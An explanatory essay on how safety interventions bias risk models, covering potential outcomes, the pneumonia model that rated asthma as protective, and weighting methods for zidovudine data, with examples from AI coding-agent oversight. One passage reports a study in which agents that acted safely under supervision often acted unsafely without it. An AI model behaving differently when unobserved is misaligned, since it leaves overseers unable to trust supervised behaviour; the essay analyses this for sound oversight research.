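# How safety interventions distort the data that risk models learn from

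## Why prevented harm can look like an absence of danger

A risk model estimates how likely a situation is to end in harm. Engineers and statisticians usually build one from records of how past situations ended, and those records are misleading wherever somebody stepped in to prevent harm. For example, an AI coding agent, which uses a language model to read files, run commands and edit code, might propose a command that would wipe a company's live database. If the user refuses and the agent tries something else, the log shows a session without damage. If users stay this attentive for a year, the log will contain almost no harm, and a model trained on it will rate the agent's most dangerous moments as safe.

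Companies now make decisions that depend on how much harm a safeguard has prevented. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve its actions one at a time. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default reviewer on several of its plans. Anyone considering such a change would want to know what users had prevented by refusing the other 3%. Some refusals will have stopped only an unwanted edit, and a few may have stopped a disaster. Counting damaged sessions under the old default would not distinguish these cases, because the harm was prevented in both.

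### Two risks from one set of records

An intervention here is any act that changes what would otherwise have happened, such as refusing a command, giving a drug, blocking a payment or grabbing the steering wheel. Statisticians reason about interventions with *potential outcomes*. Every situation has two, one if somebody intervenes (Y1) and one if nobody does (Y0). Each takes the value 1 for harm or 0 for no harm. Only one of the two happens, so only that one can be recorded, as the observed outcome Y.

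Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use this notation to distinguish two quantities that a risk model might estimate. Let X be the information recorded about a situation before anyone decides what to do. *Observed risk*, E[Y|X], is how often harm occurs among recorded situations with the same X, including those where people intervened. *Risk without intervention*, E[Y0|X], is how often harm would occur in those situations if nobody intervened. A model fitted in the ordinary way to all the records estimates observed risk.

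An invented example with 10,000 situations shows how far apart the two can be.

| | Dangerous situations | Mild situations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| With intervention | 1,900 (38 end in harm) | none |
| Without intervention | 100 (50 end in harm) | 8,000 (400 end in harm) |
| Observed risk | 88 / 2,000 = 4.4% | 400 / 8,000 = 5% |
| Risk without intervention | 50% | 5% |

A model trained on these records ranks the dangerous situations as slightly safer than the mild ones. Nobody made a recording error, and a log a thousand times longer would give the same 4.4%. (The 50% in the last row supposes that the 100 situations people left alone were typical of the dangerous group.)

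The 4.4% is a weighted average. In the dangerous group, 95% of situations carry the 2% risk that remains after an intervention, and 5% carry the full 50% risk, which gives 1.9 + 2.5 percentage points. The gap between the full risk and the observed risk therefore equals the share of situations with an intervention multiplied by the average reduction in risk from an intervention, here 0.95 × 48 = 45.6 points. This distortion grows as overseers spot more of the danger and avert it more reliably, which makes the dangerous group look safer.

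The records also understate what the interventions achieved. Harm followed in 2% of the 1,900 situations with an intervention and in 5.6% of the 8,100 without one, so intervening seems to cut the risk by a little under two thirds. In the dangerous group, it cut the risk from 50% to 2%. Epidemiologists call this distortion *confounding by indication*. It arises because people intervene for those who appear to be in most danger, so the group with the intervention was worse off to begin with. *Confounding by indication*, an entry on the reference site Catalog of Bias, describes it as very common in observational studies and able to push an apparent risk up or down.

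Treating mainly the patients at highest risk can make a useless treatment appear to increase the risk of death. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins describe 20 hypothetical heart patients. Of the 13 who receive a transplant, 7 die (54%), and of the 7 who don't, 3 die (43%). But suppose the doctors favoured patients in critical condition when choosing who got a transplant. Two thirds of the critical patients die with or without a transplant, and a quarter of the other patients do, so the transplant makes no difference to the risk in either group.

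### Changed, unseen and relabelled outcomes

An intervention can alter the data in three ways. The simplest is by changing the outcome. Someone prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred, and the record accurately shows a good outcome. This happened in the 1,900 situations above. It also happened with the patients behind a well-known pneumonia model, which rated asthma as protective because hospitals had treated asthmatics so intensively.

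An intervention can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, and Coston and colleagues distinguish it from the one they study. The outcome is missing from the record, and an analyst who drops the row or fills the gap with "no harm" can distort the data that the model learns from.

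Agent logs can have a subtler gap when they record whether a session included harm but not when it occurred. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to an agent's oversight from its existing logs, examines this case. Suppose a proposed check would have halted the agent at its third step. The check would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second, yet both sessions look identical in the log. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound the framework could certify on harm under such a check by up to 2.5 times.

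Finally, an intervention can change the label when the intervention itself is treated as the sign of danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an automated reviewer on 52 real dangerous actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. This is a sensible way to find rare events, but it can find only the danger that somebody noticed. Such labels can also overstate danger. If every refusal counts as a danger, a user who refuses harmless actions makes the agent look worse than it is.

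How much the choice matters is visible in a single set of medical records. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, analysed 2,045 Dutch patients from the day they began dialysis, with death as the harm and a kidney transplant as the intervention. For a 50-year-old, they estimated these risks over ten years:

- 43% for death at any time, with transplants going on as usual;
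- 34% for death before any transplant;
- 95% for death or a transplant, whichever came first;
- 59 to 62% for death if nobody received a transplant.

The 34% leaves out all deaths after a transplant. Counting them, as the 43% does, requires following patients after the operation. The original study stopped following patients at transplant, so the team had to link them to a national registry to find the 248 later deaths. The 95% counts the intervention as if it were the harm. The last figure is the risk without intervention. It is the least certain because it depends on accounting for why some patients got a kidney and others did not. The team adjusted at most for age, type of dialysis and three repeated health measurements. If doctors chose fitter patients in ways these variables don't capture, the true figure is lower.

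Few developers of such models seem to have realized that they were making a choice. Of the 16 earlier models of death on dialysis that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, five ended follow-up at transplantation without explaining how this changed the meaning of the result, and another five gave no account of transplants.

### When observed risk is the right number

Observed risk is the right measure when the same oversight will continue. The dialysis patient who will stay on the waiting list under the present rules should be told the 43% figure. An insurer pricing next year's claims for an agent whose users will go on refusing bad commands should use the harm recorded in the log. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk "under current care" and suggests care planning as one proper use of ordinary prediction models. Estimating this risk requires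 no theory of why people intervened, but it does assume that they will keep intervening in the same way.

Oversight of AI agents changes as users gain experience, without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Because they supervised the agent differently, a log made mostly by beginners may be a poor guide to the harm that occurs once those beginners have gained experience.

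Observed risk is misleading when the model will help decide whether to reduce the oversight, because the oversight may be what keeps the risk low. Doctors in Britain use a calculator called QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. A patient can therefore appear to be at low risk because similar patients went on to take the drug, as van Geloven and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper. In *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2017), Sperrin, Martin and colleagues found that ignoring treatment begun later led to a significant underestimate of untreated risk, and so to too little treatment.

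Zhao and colleagues show that an analyst can often judge a stricter check from the log of a more permissive one. The log already contains everything the agent did up to the point where the new check would end the session, and the company can assign its own value to that ending. This works only if nothing else about the system changes and the agent does not behave differently in anticipation of the check. A looser check is harder to judge because the old log stops or diverges where the agent would now continue. The analyst then needs similar cases in which the agent did continue, or new runs. Without either, the analyst can only estimate upper and lower bounds.

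### What a correction has to assume

The usual methods for recovering risk without intervention from records alone rely on three assumptions: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap. Together they give

E[Y0|X] = E[Y0|X, no intervention] = E[Y|X, no intervention].

The cases where nobody intervened represent all the cases that looked the same. In the worked example, each of the 100 dangerous situations without intervention represents 20, so their 50 harms become 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. Inverse-probability weighting, a standard method in epidemiology, is a more general form of this count. Hernán and Robins note that other approaches need different assumptions. One uses an *instrumental variable*, something that helps predict who gets the intervention and that the analyst hopes is as good as random.

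**Consistency** lets the analyst replace Y0 with the recorded Y in the untouched cases. It means that the outcomes in those cases are the ones that would have occurred under the specific "no intervention" the analyst has in mind. Hernán and Robins give the example of a planned transplant programme that requires surgeons to have done at least ten transplants, when every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine. Unless the extra experience makes no difference, the records describe a different treatment from the planned one.

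A supervised AI agent may behave differently because someone is watching, even if that person never intervenes. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky tasks, compared their behaviour with and without oversight. In 52% of the cases where an agent had acted safely under oversight, it acted unsafely without it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was one in five. In one scenario, the user authorised data sharing in advance and then said they would be unavailable, so some of the change may be a response to the permission rather than to the lack of supervision. Even so, supervised sessions that pass without incident are probably a poor guide to how an agent behaves unsupervised.

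**Overlap** means that every kind of situation has some chance of being left without intervention. If people had stepped in on all 2,000 dangerous situations, the records wouldn't show how often harm occurs without intervention. An analyst can check for overlap by counting the untouched cases of each kind. If there are only a few, the risk estimate is imprecise. With 50 harms in 100 untouched cases, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 40% to 60%, but with 5 harms in 10 cases, it is about 19% to 81%. Careful overseers reduce overlap because they leave fewer dangerous cases alone.

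**No unmeasured confounding** is the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. It fails if the log contains only the command and a user refused that command because they knew the server was live.

PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders, gives one example patient a higher five-year risk if she takes blood pressure medication (11%) than if she does not (8%). The likely reason is that the model leaves out earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which raised patients' risk and also led doctors to prescribe the drug. Training only on people who were not taking the drug does not help because, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, it would give her roughly the same 8%.

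Recording more about each case makes this assumption more believable but never testable, and it reduces overlap by splitting the cases into smaller groups. Hernán and Robins call verification "logically impossible". In the worked example, a test would compare the harm in the 100 untouched situations with the harm that would have occurred in the other 1,900 if they had been left alone, which cannot be observed because they were not left alone.

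Suppose the overseers could see something the log omits and left alone the cases that worried them least. The 1,900 cases in which they intervened might then have ended in harm 80% of the time without intervention, which would put the risk for the whole dangerous group at 78.5%. If the overseers were instead overstretched and missed the worst cases, the 1,900 might have ended in harm only 20% of the time without intervention, and the group's risk would be 21.5%. Both scenarios produce the same 2,000 records. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which cases go without the intervention, but few people would leave it to chance whether to stop an agent from deleting a live database.

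The usual fallback is *sensitivity analysis*. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) works through a version in which the analyst posits an unrecorded factor, uses subject knowledge to propose how strongly it might have affected the decision and the outcome, and checks how much the answer changes. An analyst unwilling to propose anything can only put bounds on the risk without intervention. In the example, these run from 2.5%, if none of the 1,900 would have come to harm, to 97.5%, if all of them would have. Adding the mild assumption that an intervention never causes harm raises the lower bound to 4.4%, which is the observed risk. Under that assumption, an ordinary model trained on these records learns the lowest value that the risk without intervention could have.

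## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Patients with mild cases would also usually be more comfortable at home. The group planned to train models on past patients to predict who would die, and to help doctors use those predictions when deciding whom to admit.

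The records covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 pieces of information about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. None described the treatment the patient received in hospital.

Cooper and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. They performed almost equally well. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

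All these patients had received hospital care. To use their death rates as a guide to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This substitutes the risk observed with an intervention, hospital treatment, for the risk without it. The obvious test would be a trial that sends patients home at random, but they ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill patients would go without hospital care.

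Making the models more cautious did not solve the problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) penalised the rule-learning program more heavily for rating a patient who died as low risk than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty 30 times as large, the program rated 35% of the test patients as low risk, and 1% of those died, which was about the level the clinicians wanted. But the penalty applied only when a patient had died, so if intensive treatment had saved a patient's life, "low risk" counted as correct, however large the penalty.

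### The asthma rule and the neural network

Neither of these papers mentions the rule that made the project famous. Rich Caruana, a member of the original group, described it two decades later with new co-authors in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). The paper reports that the rule learner found a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. It attributes this to the effective treatment they received in intensive care, where hospitals usually sent them directly. A model trained on those outcomes could recommend sending asthma patients home, where they would not get the treatment that had lowered their risk.

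The group decided to use logistic regression with real patients, although the neural network was more accurate. Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the network itself, but the group reasoned that the network must have learned it because the rule learner had. They knew of ways to correct the network for asthma, but they worried about other patterns they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression also rated asthma as protective, but anyone could read the weight on asthma and change it.

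How much accuracy this choice sacrificed is less clear than it first appears. Accuracy here is usually measured by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who came to harm than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Caruana and colleagues report 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The larger gap comes from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The AUC of their logistic regression fell from 0.83 with 800 training patients to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its variables.

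Accuracy tests could not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care. If asthma patients died less often in both groups, a model that rated asthma as protective would score better than one that did not.

### A model that doctors can read

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a *generalised additive model with pairwise interactions*, or GA2M. It has the form

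g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and g converts the probability of death into log odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

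The software fits the single-feature curves first. It then ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds the best few. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs, which made 56 terms in all. A doctor can look at each term as a graph and add up the scores for a particular patient. Being over 85 adds about 0.35 to the log odds, which would raise an 11% risk to about 15%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which would lower the same risk to about 9%.

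The GA2M was readable and also more accurate than random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In its graphs, chronic lung disease and chest pain appeared to be protective too, which the original project had not flagged. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions get earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before changing the model.

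The lower risk for patients with chest pain has at least one other possible explanation. Caruana and colleagues call the feature a "history of chest pain", but Cooper and colleagues' 1997 list describes it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. It might therefore mark a particular kind of pneumonia or lead people to seek help sooner, and either could explain the lower risk even if hospitals treated these patients no differently. The graph shows only that the feature goes with a lower risk, so an expert still has to work out why.

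### Did better care protect the asthma patients?

Caruana and colleagues cite no data for their explanation of the asthma rule. The 46 variables do not include treatment, so they could not have provided any. The explanation is an inference from what doctors know about asthma and hospitals, and several other things could have produced the same pattern.

Doctors may have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution. The dataset includes only hospital patients, so asthma would then look protective even if asthma patients received no better care than anyone else. The GA2M accounts for recorded signs of severity, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, but doctors also notice things that are never recorded. Age is a less likely explanation because the model has a separate curve for it.

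Record-keeping could also have contributed. The database stored "no asthma" both for patients without asthma and for patients whose notes did not mention it. If staff were less likely to write down asthma when a patient was very ill, some asthma patients who died would have been counted in the "no asthma" group.

Later studies give the care explanation mixed support. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* covers 473 pneumonia patients who had asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors admitted 226 of them to hospital but only 19 to intensive care, whereas Caruana and colleagues describe pneumonia patients with asthma as usually going straight to intensive care. However, the study mixes asthma with two other diseases, and American hospitals in the 1980s may have had different admission practices.

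*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compares death rates among intensive care patients who had severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 22% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34% of the 2,327 without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain this difference, since everyone had it. But the rates are not adjusted for age or severity, and doctors may send asthma patients to intensive care when they are less ill than other patients. Of the 17 patients who were having an asthma attack, 6 died, so this very small group did not show the same apparent advantage.

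The medicines that asthma patients already take could also affect their outcomes. *Factors associated with improved outcome of inhaled corticosteroid use in COVID-19* (Manfra, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that people with asthma seem less prone to bad COVID-19 outcomes and that some data suggest steroid inhalers are protective. The study of 473 pneumonia patients found no significant link between inhaled steroids and death within 30 days, but with only ten deaths, it could have missed a sizeable effect.

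Better care is still a plausible explanation, but none of this work demonstrates it for the patients in the Pittsburgh data. Van Geloven and colleagues go further in their 2024 paper on using risk models for treatment decisions, and say the assumption about home treatment turned out to be false. But they cite Caruana and colleagues, who report no death rate for asthma patients treated at home. The case against sending these patients home holds whichever explanation is right, because the 14,199 records include nobody who was treated at home and so cannot show that it would be safe.

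### Jumps at round numbers

Spotting the asthma problem required knowing that asthma should not be protective. When a feature is measured on a scale, the shape of its risk curve can also reveal an intervention. Illness usually worsens gradually, but doctors often start or step up a treatment when a test result crosses a round number, so the recorded risk may change suddenly at that number.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) built a readable model that looks for such changes and tested the idea on simulated and real data. An earlier version, released as a preprint in 2022, included results from four medical datasets. Besides sudden jumps, they found what they call counter-causal paradoxes, where patients with a worse test result die less often than patients with a better one. They attribute this to the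 more aggressive treatment that sicker patients receive.

One example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the preprint, Lengerich and colleagues reported that patients with severely raised levels had a lower risk of death than patients with moderately raised levels, even though more creatinine should generally mean more danger.

Suppose doctors treat kidney failure more aggressively once creatinine reaches 5 milligrams per decilitre. A patient at 4.9 and a patient at 5.1 are almost equally ill, but the second is more likely to get the aggressive treatment and so more likely to survive. A model that ignores treatment will learn to predict a lower risk of death just above 5 than just below it. If nothing else changes at 5, the size of that drop in risk roughly indicates how much the extra treatment helps patients near that level.

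Lengerich and colleagues linked the creatinine pattern to about 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. This suggests that doctors should consider treating the moderate group sooner. But earlier treatment might not prevent those deaths, since the two groups may differ in other ways and the treatment may help one more than the other.

This search works best when many doctors act at the same threshold. If they respond gradually, or to something that nobody recorded, the curve can be smooth and still understate the danger. The search can't be used on a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, which has no curve to inspect.

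### Why the simple repairs can fail

The quickest repair is to edit the model by hand. With a GA2M, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, though the records do not show by how much. Deleting the term gives an asthma patient the same score as a patient without asthma whose other features match, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous.

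The pattern can also remain in related features. The 46 variables include wheezing and a count of other diseases, and asthma is one of the diseases counted. If a developer removes the asthma variable and retrains the model, some of asthma's apparent protective effect may shift to wheezing. Excluding asthma patients from the training data avoids this, but the model then has no information about how asthma changes risk.

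Caruana and colleagues mention relabelling every asthma patient in the training data as a death, but point out that this confuses care with death. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study used a more moderate label, "dire outcome", for patients who died, had a severe complication, or went to intensive care because of respiratory failure, shock, or respiratory or cardiac arrest. Of the 79 dire outcomes among its test patients, 27 were intensive-care admissions without a death or a severe complication. This label captures some of the danger that treatment averted, but it would still miss an asthma patient who went to intensive care as a precaution and recovered without any of these problems.

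Another option is to add treatment as an input and calculate the risk with treatment set to "no". This fails if the model leaves out something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, as in the PREDICT example of blood pressure medication. It can also fail if the model includes something that the treatment or habit being studied has affected. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British model of COVID-19 deaths, based on more than 17 million adults, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had similar lung health. This hid some of the harm from smoking. Policymakers initially took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

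Adding treatment as an input to the pneumonia models could have caused a similar error. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so treatment may already have affected some test results. If early treatment kept a patient's blood oxygen from falling further, a model with both inputs could attribute the benefit to the blood oxygen level and underestimate the danger of withholding treatment.

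Developers sometimes train only on untreated patients. This was impossible with the Pittsburgh data, which included only hospitalized patients and so had no examples of people treated at home. In other datasets, untreated patients may have been healthier to begin with, which would make the risk look too low. Excluding everyone who starts treatment later can make the risk look too high, because patients who die early have no chance to start treatment and stay in the data, while many who live longer do start and are removed.

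The reverse mistake is also common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Every study used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Finally, a developer can ignore treatment, as the Pittsburgh group did, and estimate observed risk. The results can then depend heavily on the assumption about home treatment, as the 2005 study shows. Using data that included patients treated at home, Cooper and colleagues examined what would have happened if a neural network had decided where to treat 686 test patients. Doctors had treated 280 of them at home, and the network would have sent 394 home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. Using the network therefore seemed to avoid many admissions without reducing safety, and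 Cooper and colleagues projected savings of about $1.5 billion a year.

However, 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital. The paper's figures imply that 3 of the 132 (2.3%) had a dire outcome despite hospital care, compared with 2 of the 262 (0.8%) whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home. The projection assumes that the 132 would have done no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the assumption is more reasonable for patients at such low risk.

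The 1997 paper proposed a way to test such a model without sending patients home at random. Researchers could randomly choose which doctors have access to its predictions, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. van Geloven and colleagues recommend a similar trial between hospitals, using models that predict the outcome under each treatment option. There is some evidence that a simpler model can help. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors had access to predictions of the risk of death. Hospitals used fewer resources, and the patients were no worse off. The doctors in that trial still made the decisions, so they could admit a patient they knew had asthma.

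## HIV drugs given to the sickest patients

The hospitals in the Pittsburgh study treated each pneumonia once, over a few days or weeks. In a long illness, doctors decide on treatment again at every visit, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next. Doctors made such repeated decisions about zidovudine (AZT), the first drug used against HIV. They monitored each patient's CD4 count, which measures a type of white blood cell that HIV destroys. They were more likely to start the drug as the count fell, so patients taking it tended to be closer to death than those who were not.

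Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, tried to correct for this using data from a study that asked gay and bisexual men in four parts of the United States to come in every six months for an examination and blood tests. Their analysis covered 2,178 HIV-positive men who had no AIDS-defining illness and were not yet taking any HIV drug. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of the men started zidovudine and 750 died.

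The same records gave four very different answers about the drug:

| Analysis | Death rate on zidovudine divided by death rate off it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Adjusted for each man's condition at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Also adjusted in the ordinary way for his latest condition | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

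In the first two estimates, the drug appears to raise the death rate. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start helps only a little because it ignores what happened afterwards. A man who started out healthy, declined for three years and then got the drug is still compared with men who started out equally healthy and stayed that way. The third analysis deals with this by comparing men whose latest blood tests and symptoms were similar. It makes the drug appear to cut the death rate by 60%, but Hernán and colleagues reject this estimate too.

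### Why adjusting for the latest CD4 count fails

A causal diagram shows the difficulty, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The CD4 count at the first visit has an arrow to the decision about the drug at that visit. That decision has an arrow to the CD4 count at the second visit, which has an arrow to the second decision, and so on. Every count and every decision also has an arrow to death.

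The count at the second visit influences both the second decision and the risk of death, so an analyst studying the second decision needs to adjust for it. But the first decision also affects this count, so adjusting for it hides any benefit the first decision had through raising it, just as adjusting for lung disease hid some of the harm from smoking in the COVID-19 model. Epidemiologists call this problem *time-varying confounding* affected by earlier treatment.

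In an invented example, half the patients, chosen at random, take a drug at their first visit. The drug helps only by keeping their CD4 count up. At the second visit, doctors give another dose mainly to patients with a low count, but this dose has no effect.

| | Low count at second visit | High count at second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the first dose | 25% | 75% |
| Patients who did not | 75% | 25% |
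| Share who then get the second dose | 90% | 10% |
| Share who die | 40% | 10% |

The first dose lowers the risk of death from 32.5% to 17.5%, and the second has no effect. If the analyst ignores the counts, the second dose seems to raise the risk from 13% to 37%, because most of the patients who get it have a low count. If the analyst compares only patients with the same count, the second dose correctly appears to have no effect, but the first dose wrongly appears to have none either. Among patients with a low count, 40% die whether or not they took the first dose.

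Ordinary adjustment can also make a useless drug look protective. Hernán and colleagues use the example of zidovudine, which can reduce the number of red blood cells. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992) found more anaemia in patients who started the drug early. Suppose two men have the same low red-cell count, but only one has been taking zidovudine. The drug may have caused his low count. The other man is more likely to have a shortage of the bone marrow stem cells that produce blood, which could also put him at greater risk of dying. If nobody has measured the stem cells, comparing men with equal red-cell counts will favour the drug even if it has no effect on survival.

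These two errors can bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the 0.4 doesn't show how large either one is. Hernán and colleagues conclude that the 0.4 has no causal interpretation.

### Weighting a single decision

Inverse-probability weighting removes the link between CD4 count and the treatment decision without holding the count fixed. It gives each patient more weight the less likely their treatment decision was, given their CD4 count.

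In the earlier example of 2,000 dangerous situations, the propensity, or probability of an intervention, was 95%. Each of the 100 situations without an intervention gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, which recovers the 50% risk without intervention. Each of the other 1,900 gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which turns their 38 harms into 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. The weighted data contain the dangerous group twice, once with no interventions and once with an intervention in every situation.

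The same method gives the overall risk across all 10,000 situations in that example. Nobody intervened in the 8,000 mild ones, so each keeps a weight of 1. The risk without intervention is (1,000 + 400) / 10,000 = 14%, compared with an observed risk of 4.9%.

### Weighting a series of decisions

With repeated decisions, each person's weight depends on the whole series. Hernán and colleagues calculated theirs in four steps.

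1. **Model the propensity at each point in time.** They divided the records into 143,194 months, each belonging to one man. In 85,116 of these, the man had not yet started zidovudine. They used those months to model his chance of starting it, given his condition when the study began and his latest blood counts, symptoms and illnesses. They assumed that anyone who started the drug stayed on it.

2. **Multiply the probabilities.** Suppose a man's CD4 count is falling, and his chances of staying off the drug at three successive decisions are 90%, 70% and 40%. If he stays off it throughout, the probability of his treatment history is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252. His weight is 1/0.252, or about 4. He also stands in for similar men who did start the drug.

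3. **Stabilise the weights.** Products of many probabilities become very small, which makes some weights enormous. To limit this, the researchers replaced the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the same history predicted only from the man's condition at the start. The stabilised weight is

   sw = Π P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, V) / P(Aₖ | earlier treatment, Lₖ).

Here Aₖ is whether he is on the drug in month k, V is his condition at the start, and Lₖ is V together with his latest condition. If the predictions from V alone were 90%, 80% and 80%, the man in step 2 would get a weight of 0.576/0.252, or about 2.3. A similar man who started the drug at the third decision would get a weight of about 0.4, because men with falling counts are overrepresented among those who start.

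4. **Fit a weighted model of the outcome.** This model predicts death in each month from the time elapsed, whether the man was on zidovudine, and V. It has to include V because the stabilised weights do not remove confounding by V. It leaves out the later CD4 counts, since the weights have already dealt with them.

The weights remove the arrows from the later counts to the treatment decisions in the causal diagram and leave the other arrows in place. In the invented two-dose example, they give the correct risks of death, which are 17.5% for patients who take both doses and 32.5% for patients who take neither.

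The model in the fourth step is a *marginal structural model*. "Structural" means that it describes causes and effects, and "marginal" means that it averages over the CD4 counts that would follow each course of treatment. It extends the idea of potential outcomes to whole treatment histories. Each man has one time of death if he never takes zidovudine, another if he takes it from the start, and others for every starting date in between. The model used here is

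death rate under history a = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁a(t) + β₂V),

where λ₀(t) is a baseline death rate and a(t) is 1 when the man is on the drug and 0 when he is not. The estimate of β₁ was −0.30, so the drug multiplied the death rate by e^−0.30, or 0.74, which the table above rounds to 0.7.

Hernán and colleagues used a second set of weights to adjust for men who dropped out of the study, based on each man's chance of remaining in it. They also had to widen the confidence interval, because weighting makes one man's monthly records depend on each other and ordinary software does not account for this. The software would have given an interval of 0.62 to 0.87, while the valid interval was 0.57 to 0.96.

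### What randomised trials found

*The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports a trial that randomly assigned 282 severely ill patients to zidovudine (AZT) or a placebo for up to 24 weeks. One of the 145 patients on the drug died, compared with 19 of the 137 on the placebo, so the earliest trial evidence contradicts the idea that zidovudine was killing its users.

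Zidovudine helped much less in people who had not yet developed AIDS. *Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group, 1999) pooled nine trials in which 7,722 such participants either started zidovudine immediately or waited. Immediate treatment halved the rate at which the disease progressed in the first year, but the advantage later disappeared. The death rate with immediate treatment was 1.04 times the rate with deferred treatment, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.15.

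This result may differ from the marginal structural model's 0.74 because the model compares men who are always on the drug with men who never take it. In the trials, 61% of the deferred group eventually started treatment, which would bring the two groups' death rates closer together.

Suppose zidovudine multiplied the death rate by 0.74 whenever someone took it. If everyone in the immediate group stayed on the drug and 61% of the deferred group took it from the first day, the immediate group's death rate would be about 0.88 times the deferred group's. That is still below the trials' interval. Deferred treatment could explain the rest of the gap if the people who started it were also the most likely to die, which is plausible because doctors in these trials were waiting for signs that the disease was advancing. In the largest trial of symptom-free patients, *Concorde* (1994), 418 of the 872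 people in the deferred group started the drug, nearly all because they had become ill or had low CD4 counts.

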